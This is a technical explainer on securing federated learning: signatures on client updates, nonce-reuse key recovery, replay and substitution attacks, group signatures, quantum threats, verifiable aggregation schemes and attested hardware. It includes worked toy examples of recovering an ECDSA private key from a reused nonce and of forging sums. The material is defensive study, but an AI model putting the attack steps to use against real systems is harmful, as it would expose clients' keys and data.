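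If they follow the protocol, the aggregator and up to $L-1$ clients provably learn nothing beyond what follows from the average and their own inputs. The equations also suggest some resistance to an aggregator that tries to have one client's update decrypted, because the partial decryptions do not depend on anything the aggregator sends and work only on the complete sum, where the masks cancel. However, the proof does not cover malicious behaviour, and the aggregator could still return a false average.

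The method can only compute averages with weights fixed in advance. It also fails if one client drops out, because that client's mask no longer cancels and the others cannot decrypt. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest repeating the setup in every round when participation varies. The setup took each client less than a second, even with 512 clients. If a client left after the setup, the others would still have to restart the round. Restarting is tolerable with ten hospitals but not with thousands of phones, because some phones drop out of nearly every round.

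## What an elliptic-curve signature on an update proves

Anyone can alter a homomorphic ciphertext or replace it with a new one. A digital signature lets the aggregator detect this if the client signs the right message and the aggregator knows which public key belongs to which client.

### Elliptic-curve keys and ECDSA

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points $(x, y)$ that satisfy an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$ modulo a prime, together with an extra point that acts as zero. A fixed rule adds any two points to give a third. A client picks a random number $d$ as its private key, adds a public point $G$ to itself $d$ times, and publishes the result, $Q = dG$, as its public key. Finding $d$ from $Q$ is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

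With the equation above modulo 17 and $G = (5, 1)$, the multiples of $G$ repeat after $n = 19$ steps. If client A's private key is 7, its public key is $7G = (0, 6)$, and anyone could find the 7 by trial. On a 256-bit curve, Pollard's rho, the standard general attack, needs about $\sqrt{n}$ steps, or about $2^{128}$. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) notes that NIST rates such a curve as comparable in security to RSA with a 3,072-bit modulus.

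To sign a message with digest $e$, the client picks a fresh random number $k$, the nonce, and computes

$$r = x\text{-coordinate of } kG \bmod n, \qquad s = k^{-1}(e + rd) \bmod n.$$

The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. The aggregator computes the point

$$P = (e s^{-1})\,G + (r s^{-1})\,Q$$

and accepts if the $x$-coordinate of $P$ equals $r$ modulo $n$. Because $Q = dG$, the point $P$ is $(e + rd)s^{-1}G$, which is $kG$.

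Suppose A's digest is 5 and its nonce is 3. Then $kG$ is (10, 6), so $r$ is 10. The inverse of 3 modulo 19 is 13, so $s$ is 13 × (5 + 70) modulo 19, which is 6. To check the signature (10, 6), the aggregator computes 4$G$ + 8$Q$, gets the point (10, 6) again, and accepts.

### How a repeated nonce reveals the private key

If a client signs two digests $e$ and $e'$ with the same nonce, both signatures have the same $r$. Subtracting one equation for $s$ from the other removes the private key and gives the nonce, from which the private key follows:

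$$k = \frac{e - e'}{s - s'}, \qquad d = \frac{sk - e}{r} \pmod n.$$

If A reuses $k = 3$ to sign the digest 12, its second signature is (10, 2). An observer can then recover $k$ by computing $(5 - 12)/(6 - 2) = 12/4 = 3$ modulo 19, and A's private key by computing $(6 × 3 - 5)/10 = 7$ modulo 19.

Sony reused a nonce when it signed software for the PlayStation 3, and hackers announced in 2010 that they could recover the key. A sensor that starts with the same random state after every reboot could also repeat a nonce, which would expose its key after two rounds of training. Even a few predictable bits in each nonce can be enough to reveal the key if an attacker collects the many signatures that a long training project produces.

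RFC 6979, a 2013 specification, removes the need for randomness during signing without changing verification. The client derives the nonce $k$ from its private key and the digest with a keyed hash function. Different digests then produce unrelated nonces, while signing the same digest twice produces the same signature, so an attacker learns nothing new from the second one.

Ed25519, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2011, uses a similar idea on a different curve. The client hashes a secret seed to obtain a private number $d$ and a second secret $z$. To sign a message $M$ it computes

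$$k = H(z, M), \qquad R = kG, \qquad S = k + H(R, Q, M)\,d \bmod n,$$

and the verifier checks that $SG = R + H(R, Q, M)\,Q$. A signature takes 64 bytes and a public key 32.

Deterministic nonces are vulnerable on devices that an attacker can physically access. If the attacker disturbs the processor while it signs the same message a second time, the nonce may stay the same while another part of the calculation changes, which can reveal the key. Some implementations therefore mix fresh randomness into the nonce derivation, which still protects the key if only the random number generator fails.

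### What unforgeability covers

The usual security definition, which *PQS-BFL* (Commey and Crosby, 2025) also adopts, is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. The attacker may obtain signatures on any messages it chooses, and wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message the client never signed. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

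Unforgeability alone does not stop replay, because an old message sent again with its original signature does not count as a forgery. The definition also allows a second valid signature on the same message. With ECDSA, anyone can replace $s$ with $n - s$ and the signature stays valid, so both (10, 6) and (10, 13) are valid in the toy example. An aggregator that looks for duplicates should therefore compare clients and round numbers, not signature bytes.

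Some papers credit signatures with protections they don't provide. *Towards Sustainable IoT*, by Qureshi, Malik and colleagues, says that signatures give additional protection to sensitive local data, and it presents its ECDSA-based system as a defence against poisoning. The paper also treats ECDSA as an answer to Pollard's rho attack on elliptic curves, but ECDSA depends on the same discrete logarithm problem that the attack solves. Protection against the attack comes from choosing a large enough curve.

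### What the client should sign

The signed message should contain the round number, the client's identity, the encryption parameters, the claimed number of examples and the digest of the ciphertext. In the running example, A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and the correct average for the first weight is 0.45. An attacker on the network can exploit each missing field:

| Field left out | What the attacker does | Result |
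|---|---|---|
| Round number | Sends A's old update again | A's old training step counts again |
| Client identity | Registers a second public key that accepts A's signature | The attacker gets credit for A's update |
| Encryption parameters | Changes the stated CKKS scale from 1,000 to 100 | The aggregator multiplies A's values by ten to match the others, and the average becomes 1.26 |
| Number of examples | Changes A's 100 to 9,100 | The average becomes 0.855 |
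| Digest of the ciphertext | Attaches A's signature to a ciphertext of its own | The attacker chooses A's update |

Replay is easy because the attacker doesn't have to read or change anything. A's training moved the first weight from 0.50 to 0.90. If clients send changes in weights, A's change of 0.40 moves the average by 0.04, since A has a tenth of the data. An attacker who blocks A's later updates and delivers the old one instead for 20 rounds adds 0.8 to the weight, minus whatever the other clients' training reverses. If the clients make new encryption keys for every round, an old ciphertext decrypts to nearly random numbers and ruins the average.

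The aggregator must also accept only one update per client in each round, because a round number doesn't stop an attacker from delivering the same update twice within that round. A client that uses one signing key for several projects also needs to include the project's name in the signed message.

The identity attack works because two points on the curve, $kG$ and $-kG$, have the same $x$-coordinate. Anyone who sees a signature can compute from each point a public key that verifies it. For A's signature, the two keys are (0, 6), which is A's own, and (13, 10). Unless the signed message names A, an attacker can register (13, 10) without knowing its private key and claim a reward for A's contribution.

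The fields also need an unambiguous format. If a client joins the digits, "12100" could mean round 1 with 2,100 examples or round 12 with 100.

In PQS-BFL, a system that uses post-quantum signatures, the client signs only the hash of its weights. It submits the hash and signature to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract Commey and Crosby describe checks the signature against the client's registered key but does not check the round, so protection against replay would depend on the blockchain's own transaction signatures. They acknowledge that these may be classical signatures such as ECDSA, which PQS-BFL is supposed to replace.

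### Why signing a digest is enough

The encrypted update for a million weights is about 30 MB, and its SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes. The aggregator computes the digest of the ciphertext it received and compares it with the one in the signed message. To substitute another ciphertext, an attacker would have to find one with the same digest, which is impractical.

The digest should cover all the ciphertexts of an update in order. The 30 MB update consists of 489 ciphertexts. If the client signed each one separately without its position, an attacker could swap two of them, putting weights into the wrong layer, and every signature would still be valid.

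Clients should hash the ciphertext rather than the weights, because an aggregator that cannot read the weights cannot check a hash of them. Publishing a hash of the weights also breaks the encryption's semantic security, since an attacker can hash candidate updates and look for a match. PQS-BFL can safely hash the weights only because its aggregator already receives them in readable form.

A signature on a ciphertext does not prove that the signer knows what the ciphertext contains. Suppose a malicious client, M, obtains A's ciphertext. M can add an encryption of zero so that the bytes look different, sign the result in its own name and claim to have trained on 9,000 examples. The average for the first weight becomes 0.855, close to A's private value of 0.90, and M can read the average like every other client. A private channel between A and the aggregator keeps the ciphertext from M unless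 the aggregator colludes. Without that protection, clients need to prove that they know the numbers they encrypted.

### Signatures reveal who took part

The aggregator has to check each signature before adding the update to the sum, because afterwards the updates are no longer separate. The signature therefore has to stay outside the homomorphic encryption, which lets the aggregator see which client took part in which round. Encrypting the connection hides this from anyone watching the network, but not from the aggregator.

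Records of who took part in training can reveal sensitive information. A clinic's participation in a study of a rare disease suggests that it treats patients who have the disease, and the rounds in which a phone takes part can show when its owner leaves it idle. Blockchains make these records public and permanent. İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025) object in *FedPoP* that anyone can use them to link a client's contributions and compile statistics about its activity.

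Public records can also protect clients' gradients. İşler and colleagues describe a "deceiving attack" on masked aggregation, in which the server tells some clients that others are offline to recover individual gradients. An earlier scheme prevents this by making the server announce on a public ledger who is online, a check that full anonymity would remove.

### Registering keys

A signature ties an update to a key. To tie the key to a hospital or a phone, somebody has to check who owns the key and record the result, usually in a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular client. With ten hospitals, the coordinator can check each key by telephone. It should also ask each hospital to sign a random number, which shows that the hospital has the private key. The attacker who wanted to register (13, 10) would fail this test.

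Clients should generate their own private keys, as they do in PQS-BFL. If a coordinator generates the keys, it can keep copies and forge signatures for any client that nobody can distinguish from real ones. A coordinator that only certifies keys could still issue a false certificate in a client's name, but the client could use that certificate as evidence of the fraud. Publishing all certificates in a log makes such fraud easier to notice.

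Someone who steals a device or copies its key can sign valid updates until the coordinator revokes the key. The aggregator needs to check a current list of revoked keys in every round, or accept only certificates that expire within days. Storing the key in a secure chip prevents copying, but a thief who can unlock the device can still sign. The aggregator should also record when each update arrived, because a thief can write any round number into a message.

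Revoking a stolen key does not remove the thief's earlier updates from the model. The coordinator may have to retrain from the last model saved before the theft. If the aggregator deletes the individual encrypted updates after adding them up, it cannot simply subtract the bad ones later.

Signatures also don't stop one party from registering as many clients. If an attacker adds ten identities to the running example and each claims 600 training examples, the attacker has 6,000 of the 7,000 claimed examples and 86% of the weight in the average. Fake identities also threaten other clients' privacy. If any seven of ten clients can decrypt together, a party registered as seven of them can decrypt every update alone. Organisations can prevent this by vetting members. A service with millions of phones can require an account or proof from the hardware that each phone is genuine, which makes fake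 identities expensive but not impossible.

### Hiding the signer in a group

A group signature proves that some registered member signed a message without revealing which one. Each member has a different private key, but the verifier uses a single public key for the whole group. On its own, a group signature would let one client send a hundred updates per round unnoticed.

*BlocksecRT-DETR* (Tahera, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with signatures that anyone can link within a round but not between rounds. Its clients are vehicles and roadside cameras that learn to detect objects, and roadside units verify and average their updates. A common way to build such signatures is to include a tag $T = H(t)^{x}$, where $x$ is the client's secret and $H$ maps the round number $t$ to an element of a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The client also proves, without revealing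 $x$, that the tag is correct and that $x$ belongs to a registered client. If a client signs twice in round 7, both signatures have the same tag, so the roadside unit discards the second update. The client's tag for round 8 looks unrelated to the one for round 7.

In a case study, the blockchain component added 400 milliseconds per round, and the ledger stayed below 12 KB. The design relies heavily on the authority that issues the clients' private signing keys. Tahera and colleagues assume that this authority is trustworthy during setup and plays no part afterwards, but if it kept the keys, it could sign as any client in any later round. Some group signature schemes avoid this by letting each member choose a secret that the authority never learns.

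Other information can undo the anonymity. Tahera and colleagues note that an eavesdropper may infer clients' identities from network traffic. A client that states it has 14,203 examples can also be identified if no other client has exactly that number. The roadside units can read the updates too, and in the experiments each of the five clients had no examples of one kind of object, such as trams or trucks. A client's updates might well show which kind was missing and so identify the client in every round. Homomorphic encryption would hide this from the roadside units.

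FedPoP lets clients prove later that they helped to train a model. At least a set number of clients jointly produce one threshold signature, which does not reveal who signed. A client can then prove that it took part without revealing its identity, and nobody can link two such proofs to the same client. İşler and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds of extra time per round and 0.06 seconds per proof. The signature covers the global model, so the aggregator can't use it to identify where an individual update came from.

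### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could solve both the factoring problem behind Paillier and the discrete logarithm problem behind ECDSA and Ed25519. Estimates of how large it must be have fallen quickly. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million elementary gates would be enough to break a 256-bit curve. That corresponds to fewer than half a million physical qubits, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports a running time of minutes. Current machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits.

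In October 2026 the French company Alice & Bob published lower estimates for its own type of hardware, "cat qubits". InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026) reports about 29,600 qubits and 62 minutes for a 256-bit curve. For a 2,048-bit RSA modulus, the estimate is 22,593 qubits and three days (also reported in Ivezic's *Alice & Bob*, 2026). The same attack would break Paillier with a modulus of that length, but no machine capable of these attacks exists. The estimates assume that one kind of error almost never occurs. If it occurs about once an hour, the number of qubits for RSA doubles to around 45,000.

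The danger begins earlier for encryption than for signatures. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which attackers store encrypted data until they can read it. This threatens recorded Paillier ciphertexts even if the clients later replace the scheme, but forging a client's signature in 2040 cannot change a model that finished training in 2027.

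A client usually keeps one signing key for a whole project, so an attacker who needs an hour to compute it can impersonate the client in every later round of training. Forgery also undermines logs that must serve as evidence for many years. Once quantum computers can compute private keys, an auditor will need separate evidence that an ECDSA entry existed before then, such as a timestamp with a post-quantum signature, to distinguish it from a recent forgery.

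One reason Commey and Crosby give for PQS-BFL is that someone may later break the encryption on today's data. That risk is a reason to replace the encryption, but PQS-BFL does not encrypt updates.

A system that combines CKKS with ECDSA, such as RPFL, uses lattice-based encryption, which is thought to resist quantum attacks, but its signatures could be forged by a quantum computer. The encrypted updates may also be at risk if clients exchange secrets over ordinary connections. In threshold schemes such as MOSAIC-FL, clients send each other shares of the decryption key. If an elliptic-curve key exchange protects those messages, an attacker who records them could later use a quantum computer to recover the shares, rebuild the key and decrypt the updates.

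### Official deadlines

US policy reflects this difference in urgency. Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 requires the most sensitive federal systems to use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

NIST published its general timetable in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms are deprecated after 2030, meaning that users may continue at their own risk, and disallowed after 2035. Ivezic notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) that deprecation applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so moving to a larger curve does not help.

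These rules do not bind a private hospital network, but they will influence which algorithms its software supports. NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, so a project that starts now and is meant to run into the 2030s should at least make its signature algorithm replaceable.

### Signatures that resist quantum attacks

NIST standardised ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme, in 2024. Commey and Crosby compared its middle version, ML-DSA-65, with ECDSA and two other post-quantum schemes on a desktop computer:

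| Scheme | Signature | Time to sign | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 71 bytes | 0.16 ms | 0.15 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 0.66 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 3.28 ms | 0.30 ms |
| SPHINCS+-SHA2-128s | 7,856 bytes | 131.9 ms | 3.64 ms |

An ML-DSA-65 public key is 1,952 bytes. The 178 bytes listed for an ECDSA key include the file format overhead; the key itself is only 33 bytes in compressed form.

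The larger signatures are still small compared with homomorphic ciphertexts. An ML-DSA-65 signature adds about 0.01% to a 30 MB update and just over 1% to the 287 KB ciphertext of the tiny Swedish heart model. Based on times from an Intel Core i5 processor, an aggregator could verify a thousand of these signatures in about half a second. Signing takes longer on small devices.

In training runs on MNIST with three clients, rounds took 9.0 seconds with ML-DSA and 8.1 seconds with ECDSA. Accuracy was about 99% with either scheme and without signatures, as expected, since signing an update does not change it.

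The results for the blockchain are much weaker evidence. Commey and Crosby only estimated that a smart contract needs about nine times as much computation to verify an ML-DSA signature as an ECDSA one, because the blockchain had no built-in support for ML-DSA. The abstract gives an average transaction time of 4.8 seconds, but the results list 0.03 to 0.37 seconds on a blockchain simulated on one machine. The listed computation per client also falls to exactly three tenths with ten clients and one tenth with thirty, as though only three clients had submitted anything. Verifying one signature should take the same work however many clients there are, so these figures do not support the claim that the blockchain part scales well.

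## Checking that the aggregator computed the right sum

Signatures let the aggregator check the clients' updates, but they don't verify the sum it computes. Clients need a separate way to check that sum, because a wrong sum of ciphertexts still decrypts normally.

### What a dishonest aggregator can do

In the running example, clients A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 examples and local weights of (0.90, −0.10), (0.60, −0.40) and (0.30, −0.20). Suppose the aggregator is meant to multiply each ciphertext by the client's number of examples and add the results. The clients then decrypt the sum and divide by 1,000, which should give (0.45, −0.25). All three ciphertexts arrive with valid signatures, and the aggregator does one of the following:

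| What the aggregator does | What the clients get | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out C and multiplies A and B by 250 and 750 | (0.675, −0.325) | 60% of the data has no influence |
| Swaps the multipliers of A and C | (0.75, −0.20) | The smallest client dominates |
| Returns the previous round's encrypted sum | (0.50, −0.20) | The round's training is lost |
| Multiplies A's ciphertext by 1,000 and submits it as the sum | (0.90, −0.10) | A's private weights are exposed |

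None of these results looks wrong in itself. In the last case, A would recognise its own weights, but by then the other clients would have seen them too. If the aggregator also receives the decrypted result, as it does in xMK-CKKS, it can keep A from noticing by adding a vector of its own before decryption and subtracting it afterwards.

According to Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, a server might return a wrong sum to save computation by skipping part of the work, to plant hidden behaviour in the model, or to extract private information.

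Morona-Mínguez and colleagues call correctness of the sum "aggregate integrity", but their definition doesn't specify which clients the sum must include. In many protocols the aggregator announces who dropped out, so it can falsely report that client C dropped out and return a correct sum for clients A and B. To catch this, C has to see the list of participants and be able to object.

### Why the clients' signatures do not cover the sum

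Each client's signature covers the digest of that client's ciphertext, so it can't be used to verify the sum, which has an unrelated digest. ECDSA also provides no way to combine the three clients' signatures into a valid signature on the sum of their ciphertexts. The aggregator can sign the sum, which gives clients evidence of who sent it but not that it is correct.

*Secure and Verifiable Edge-Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses aggregate signatures in a system for drones. An aggregate signature combines many signatures into one so that the server can check them all in a single step. The term can mislead, because this check shows that the drones signed their updates but not that the server added them up correctly.

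Clients who help with decryption cannot recognise a wrong ciphertext by examining it. Kanpak and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a client had a rule for accepting encrypted sums and refusing encrypted individual updates, an attacker could use the same rule to tell encryptions of different messages apart, which semantic security rules out. A client therefore has to check how the aggregator produced the ciphertext.

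### Adding the ciphertexts again

Homomorphic addition needs no private key and no randomness, so anyone with the signed inputs can repeat it and get the same bits. In the earlier toy example, A and B sent the ciphertexts (6239, 4721) and (5631, 8156), which add up to (1870, 2877) modulo 10,000. A client can check both signatures, do the addition and compare the result with the aggregator's. If the aggregator submits A's ciphertext instead of the sum, the client refuses to help decrypt it. The check comes before decryption, so it protects A's privacy as well as the average.

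Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that the addition takes only seconds, so the main obstacle is network traffic. With a 30 MB update, each of ten hospitals would download 270 MB of other hospitals' ciphertexts per round, and each of a thousand clients would download about 30 GB. Clients that share one private key should not do this, because each could decrypt the updates it downloads.

A small committee, perhaps chosen by lottery as in the Algorand blockchain, can repeat the addition for everyone. If a fifth of all clients secretly work for the aggregator, all five members of a random committee will be among them about once in 3,000 draws. The clients also need a rule for disagreements. If one objection is enough to reject a sum, a single dishonest member can block every round. If the majority decides, the aggregator controls the outcome about 6% of the time. Signed inputs let other clients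 settle a dispute by doing the addition themselves.

In some systems, every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats the aggregation. In *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning among organisations, Korneev and Ramon (2024) warn that this works only if the blockchain's assumptions hold. One protocol they review requires honest parties to hold 70% of the stake, the currency that determines voting power. They found such assumptions harder to identify for other protocols.

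Repeating the server's work to check it is much harder when the server does more than add. In HE-OFT, the system of Kanpak and colleagues in which nobody decrypts the shared model, answering one query takes minutes of encrypted computation. A checker would need the encrypted final layer and the encrypted query, and would have to repeat the whole computation for every query. Spot checks are not enough because, with four classes, the final layer fits into one ciphertext, so one unchecked request could expose all of it. The server could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did the computation correctly without revealing anything else. HE-OFT includes neither safeguard and assumes an honest server.

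### Hashes that can be combined

With a homomorphic hash, clients can check a sum without downloading one another's updates. The hash of a sum equals the product of the hashes of its parts. For a vector of two integers, one such function is

$$H(w_1, w_2) = g^{w_1} h^{w_2} \bmod p.$$

With $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, an update of (2, 3) from A has the hash 4 × 27 = 108, or 16 modulo 23. An update of (4, 1) from B has the hash 16 × 3 = 48, or 2 modulo 23. The product of the hashes is 32, or 9 modulo 23. The true sum, (6, 4), also has the hash 9. If the aggregator returns (6, 5) instead, the clients compute a hash of 4 and reject the sum.

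With a large enough $p$ and suitable $g$ and $h$, finding a second vector with the same hash is as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem. Clients also have to sign their hashes, or the aggregator could replace them with ones that match its false result.

Attackers can test guesses against any plain hash of the weights, so schemes add randomness. LightVeriFL, for example, uses Pedersen commitments, which multiply in a random factor that hides the value. Computing a power for every weight is also slow. In *EIFL*, Liao, Li and Wang (2026) timed five verification schemes. The slowest was VeriFL, which uses a homomorphic hash on an elliptic curve. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes how LightVeriFL reduces this work by checking several rounds in one batch. However, clients may then train on a false average for several rounds before they find out.

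Designers have repeatedly got such checks wrong. According to *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), the designers of VERSA found a vulnerability in VerifyNet, one of the earliest schemes. Zhou reports that VERSA also has known problems and that other researchers have broken a later scheme, VOSA.

### Signatures that can be combined

A homomorphic authenticator is a signature that, unlike ECDSA, lets anyone combine signatures on several vectors into a valid signature on their sum. In the multi-key version, each client signs with its own key. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo et al., 2025) applies an existing scheme of this kind to federated learning.

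A trusted party first generates public parameters and can then go offline. Each client creates a key pair and posts the verification key in a public register. In every round, each client divides its update into columns, signs each column, masks the weights, and sends the masked weights and signatures to the aggregator. The aggregator adds the masked updates, combines the signatures column by column, and returns both results. Each client checks the combined signatures against the verification keys of the clients that took part, and rejects the round if any column fails.

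If the aggregator adds its own vector to the sum, the combined signature no longer matches. If it also adds its signature on that vector, the check still fails, because the aggregator's key is not one of the participants' keys.

Bottoni and colleagues tested updates of one million weights in ten columns:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Client signs its update | 2.8 s |
| Aggregator combines the signatures of 1,000 clients | 15 ms |
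| Client checks the sum | 10 ms |
| Size of the signatures | 0.28 KB per column, or 2.8 KB per update |

The weights have to be integers, so clients round them first. Rounding to four decimal places gave the same accuracy as ordinary training, but with two, accuracy on the CIFAR image set fell from 79% to 10%.

The scheme is "context-hiding", meaning that a combined signature reveals nothing about the separate inputs beyond their sum. But the aggregator also receives each client's own signatures, and the verification keys are public, so it can guess a column of client A's update and check the guess against A's signature. Guessing 100,000 weights at once is infeasible, but a client with a tiny model or only a few plausible updates would need to hide its signatures as well. Each signature should also cover the round number, which the simplified description by Bottoni and colleagues leaves out.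 Otherwise, the aggregator could resend last round's sum and signature, and they would pass verification.

### EIFL: a test vector derived from the result

Another check needs less computation and uses the inner product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The clients share a secret random vector $k$. Each client sends the inner product of $k$ with its own update, and these numbers must add up to the inner product of $k$ with the returned sum. In Zhou's version, two servers each supply half of the secret from which the clients generate $k$, so neither server knows $k$. The probability that a forged sum passes is about one divided by the modulus, and checking 20,000 weights takes a client 9.5 ms. But if one client gives a server the missing half, that server can calculate $k$ and forge sums that pass.

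EIFL, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, does not need a secret vector. The clients derive the vector from a hash of the result the aggregator returns, so the aggregator has to choose its result before it can know the vector.

EIFL hides updates with masks and symmetric encryption rather than homomorphic encryption. In addition to the masks that pairs of clients share, each client adds a mask of its own that does not cancel in the sum, so the aggregator sees only a masked sum. After the aggregator returns this sum, the clients use AES, a standard symmetric cipher, to encrypt the information needed to remove the remaining masks and send it to one another. The aggregator forwards these messages but cannot read them, so the global model stays hidden from it.

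Suppose A's update is (4, 7, 2) and B's is (5, 1, 6), and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The shared masks cancel, so the example omits them.

1. A's own mask is (20, 60, 5), so it sends (24, 67, 7). B's is (11, 30, 70), so it sends (16, 31, 76). Both sign what they send.
2. The aggregator returns the masked sum, (40, 98, 83).
3. Both clients hash this result and use the digest as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which gives them the same vector $V$, say (17, 5, 60).
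4. A computes the inner product of $V$ with its unmasked update: 68 + 35 + 120 = 223, or 21. B gets 85 + 5 + 360 = 450, or 46. They mask and sign these numbers and exchange them through the aggregator.
5. The clients exchange the information about their masks. Removing the masks gives the sum (9, 8, 8) and an inner-product total of 21 + 46 = 67.
6. Each client computes $V \cdot (9, 8, 8)$ = 153 + 40 + 480 = 673, which also reduces to 67, and accepts.

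Now suppose the aggregator adds 5 to the first entry and returns (45, 98, 83). The hash changes completely, so the vector derived from it changes too, perhaps to (62, 88, 3). A and B get inner products of 62 and 12, which total 74. Removing the masks gives the false sum (14, 8, 8), whose inner product with the new vector is 1,596, or 81 after modular reduction. Both clients reject the result because 81 does not match 74.

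In general, if the false sum differs from the true one by a vector $\delta$, the two totals differ by $V \cdot \delta$, and the forgery passes only if $V \cdot \delta$ is zero. Because $V$ behaves like a random vector that the aggregator could not choose, the forgery passes with probability $1/p$ for a prime modulus $p$. That is about 1% in the toy example and about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ with a 128-bit modulus.

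The modulus has to be large because the aggregator can test forgeries before sending one. It knows the true masked sum, so it can take any false result, calculate the corresponding $V$ and $\delta$, and check whether the forgery would pass. About $p$ attempts should be enough, and with a 32-bit modulus an ordinary computer could make that many. Liao and colleagues do not state their modulus. Their argument that the aggregator would have to search the space of all possible vectors overstates the difficulty, because roughly one false result in $p$ would pass. Zhou's scheme can use a smaller modulus because a server that does not know $k$ cannot test a forgery before sending it.

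With 20 clients, Liao and colleagues measured the following time and traffic per round:

| Weights | Client's total time | Part spent on checking | Client's total traffic | Server's total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.72 s | 51 ms | 137 KB | 2.68 MB |
| 40,000 | 1.05 s | 69 ms | 255 KB | 4.97 MB |
| 60,000 | 1.40 s | 88 ms | 372 KB | 7.26 MB |
| 80,000 | 1.76 s | 106 ms | 489 KB | 9.55 MB |

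The check accounts for only 1.56 KB of each client's traffic, whatever the model's size, because each client contributes one number and one signature. Encrypting and decrypting the information about the masks adds less than a millisecond. The times come from a workstation simulation and leave out network delays, which matter in a protocol with six rounds of messages. EIFL also rounds weights to 16 bits. On three image data sets, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and training needed 12 to 22 more rounds.

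If a client drops out before sending its inner product, the aggregator resends that client's signed, masked update so that the others can subtract it.

### Using these checks with homomorphic encryption

EIFL and the authenticators of Bottoni and colleagues check the unmasked weights, so clients who applied them to homomorphic encryption in the same way would have to decrypt before checking. If the aggregator had submitted A's ciphertext as the sum, the clients would detect the false average only after decrypting A's weights. These checks also require exact sums, so CKKS would work only if the clients could round away all of its noise.

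Checking the ciphertexts avoids both problems, because ciphertexts are lists of integers that add up exactly, even in CKKS. For instance, clients could derive EIFL's vector from a hash of the summed ciphertext and exchange signed inner products of that vector with their own ciphertexts. They would agree to decrypt only if these products added up to the vector's inner product with the summed ciphertext. The primes in a CKKS modulus are usually 60 bits or shorter, so this check would need several random vectors per round.

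*PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the work between two servers, each of which checks the other's results against commitments from the clients. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its share of the decryption and the round ends. This protection fails if the servers collude.

### When a client helps the aggregator

Liao and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol and do not help the aggregator. Privacy as well as correctness depends on this assumption, because each EIFL client can decrypt the messages about everyone's masks. If a single client gave the aggregator its keys, the aggregator could read the global model.

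Nearly all protocols for checking aggregation assume that the server does not collude with a client. Korneev and Ramon compared 17 protocols, 15 of which use a server or blockchain miners. They list none of the 15 as secure against a server that colludes with a client to get around the check.

Part of this weakness is unavoidable. If the aggregator wants to raise the first weight by 5, B can add 5 to its own update. The returned sum is then correct, so it passes every check on the addition. Only a check on B's update could detect the manipulation.

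### Running the aggregator on attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's administrators read the program's data or alter its behaviour. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explains that each chip can use its own cryptographic identity to certify exactly which firmware, operating system and software it is running, a process known as attestation. Before sending an update, a client can check that the attested program is the published aggregation code.

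Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google now uses TEEs to train models for its Gboard keyboard:

1. Google publishes the training program, and an access policy naming it, in a public log.
2. A phone checks that the log contains both this policy and the software of a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
3. The phone encrypts its data with a key from that service and ties the data to the policy.
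4. The key service gives decryption keys only to a TEE whose attested software matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model inside the TEE and releases only the results that its published code allows.

The phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates. They need to do this only once, and the server does the training. Google adopted a broader definition of federated learning in 2024, based on clients' control over their data instead of where each computation takes place. One English keyboard model took three weeks to train on the server, compared with two months for its predecessor. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million weights.

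The system also prevents the operator from rerunning old rounds. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service records the latest release, so the program can restart only from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205. If it could restart from an earlier state, it might release a second version of the round-200 model with different random noise, and comparing the two would reveal more about the data.

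Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the published code to check that the program is correct. Attestation also does not ensure that the operator delivers every client's upload to the TEE. In Google's system, the operator can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

Clients also have to trust the chip makers, here AMD and Intel, and the physical security of the machines. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. One is that an attacker can infer secrets through side channels such as timing or memory use. If a TEE handles readable data, a flaw in it can expose everyone's data at once, whereas a broken hash or inner-product check only lets a false sum through.

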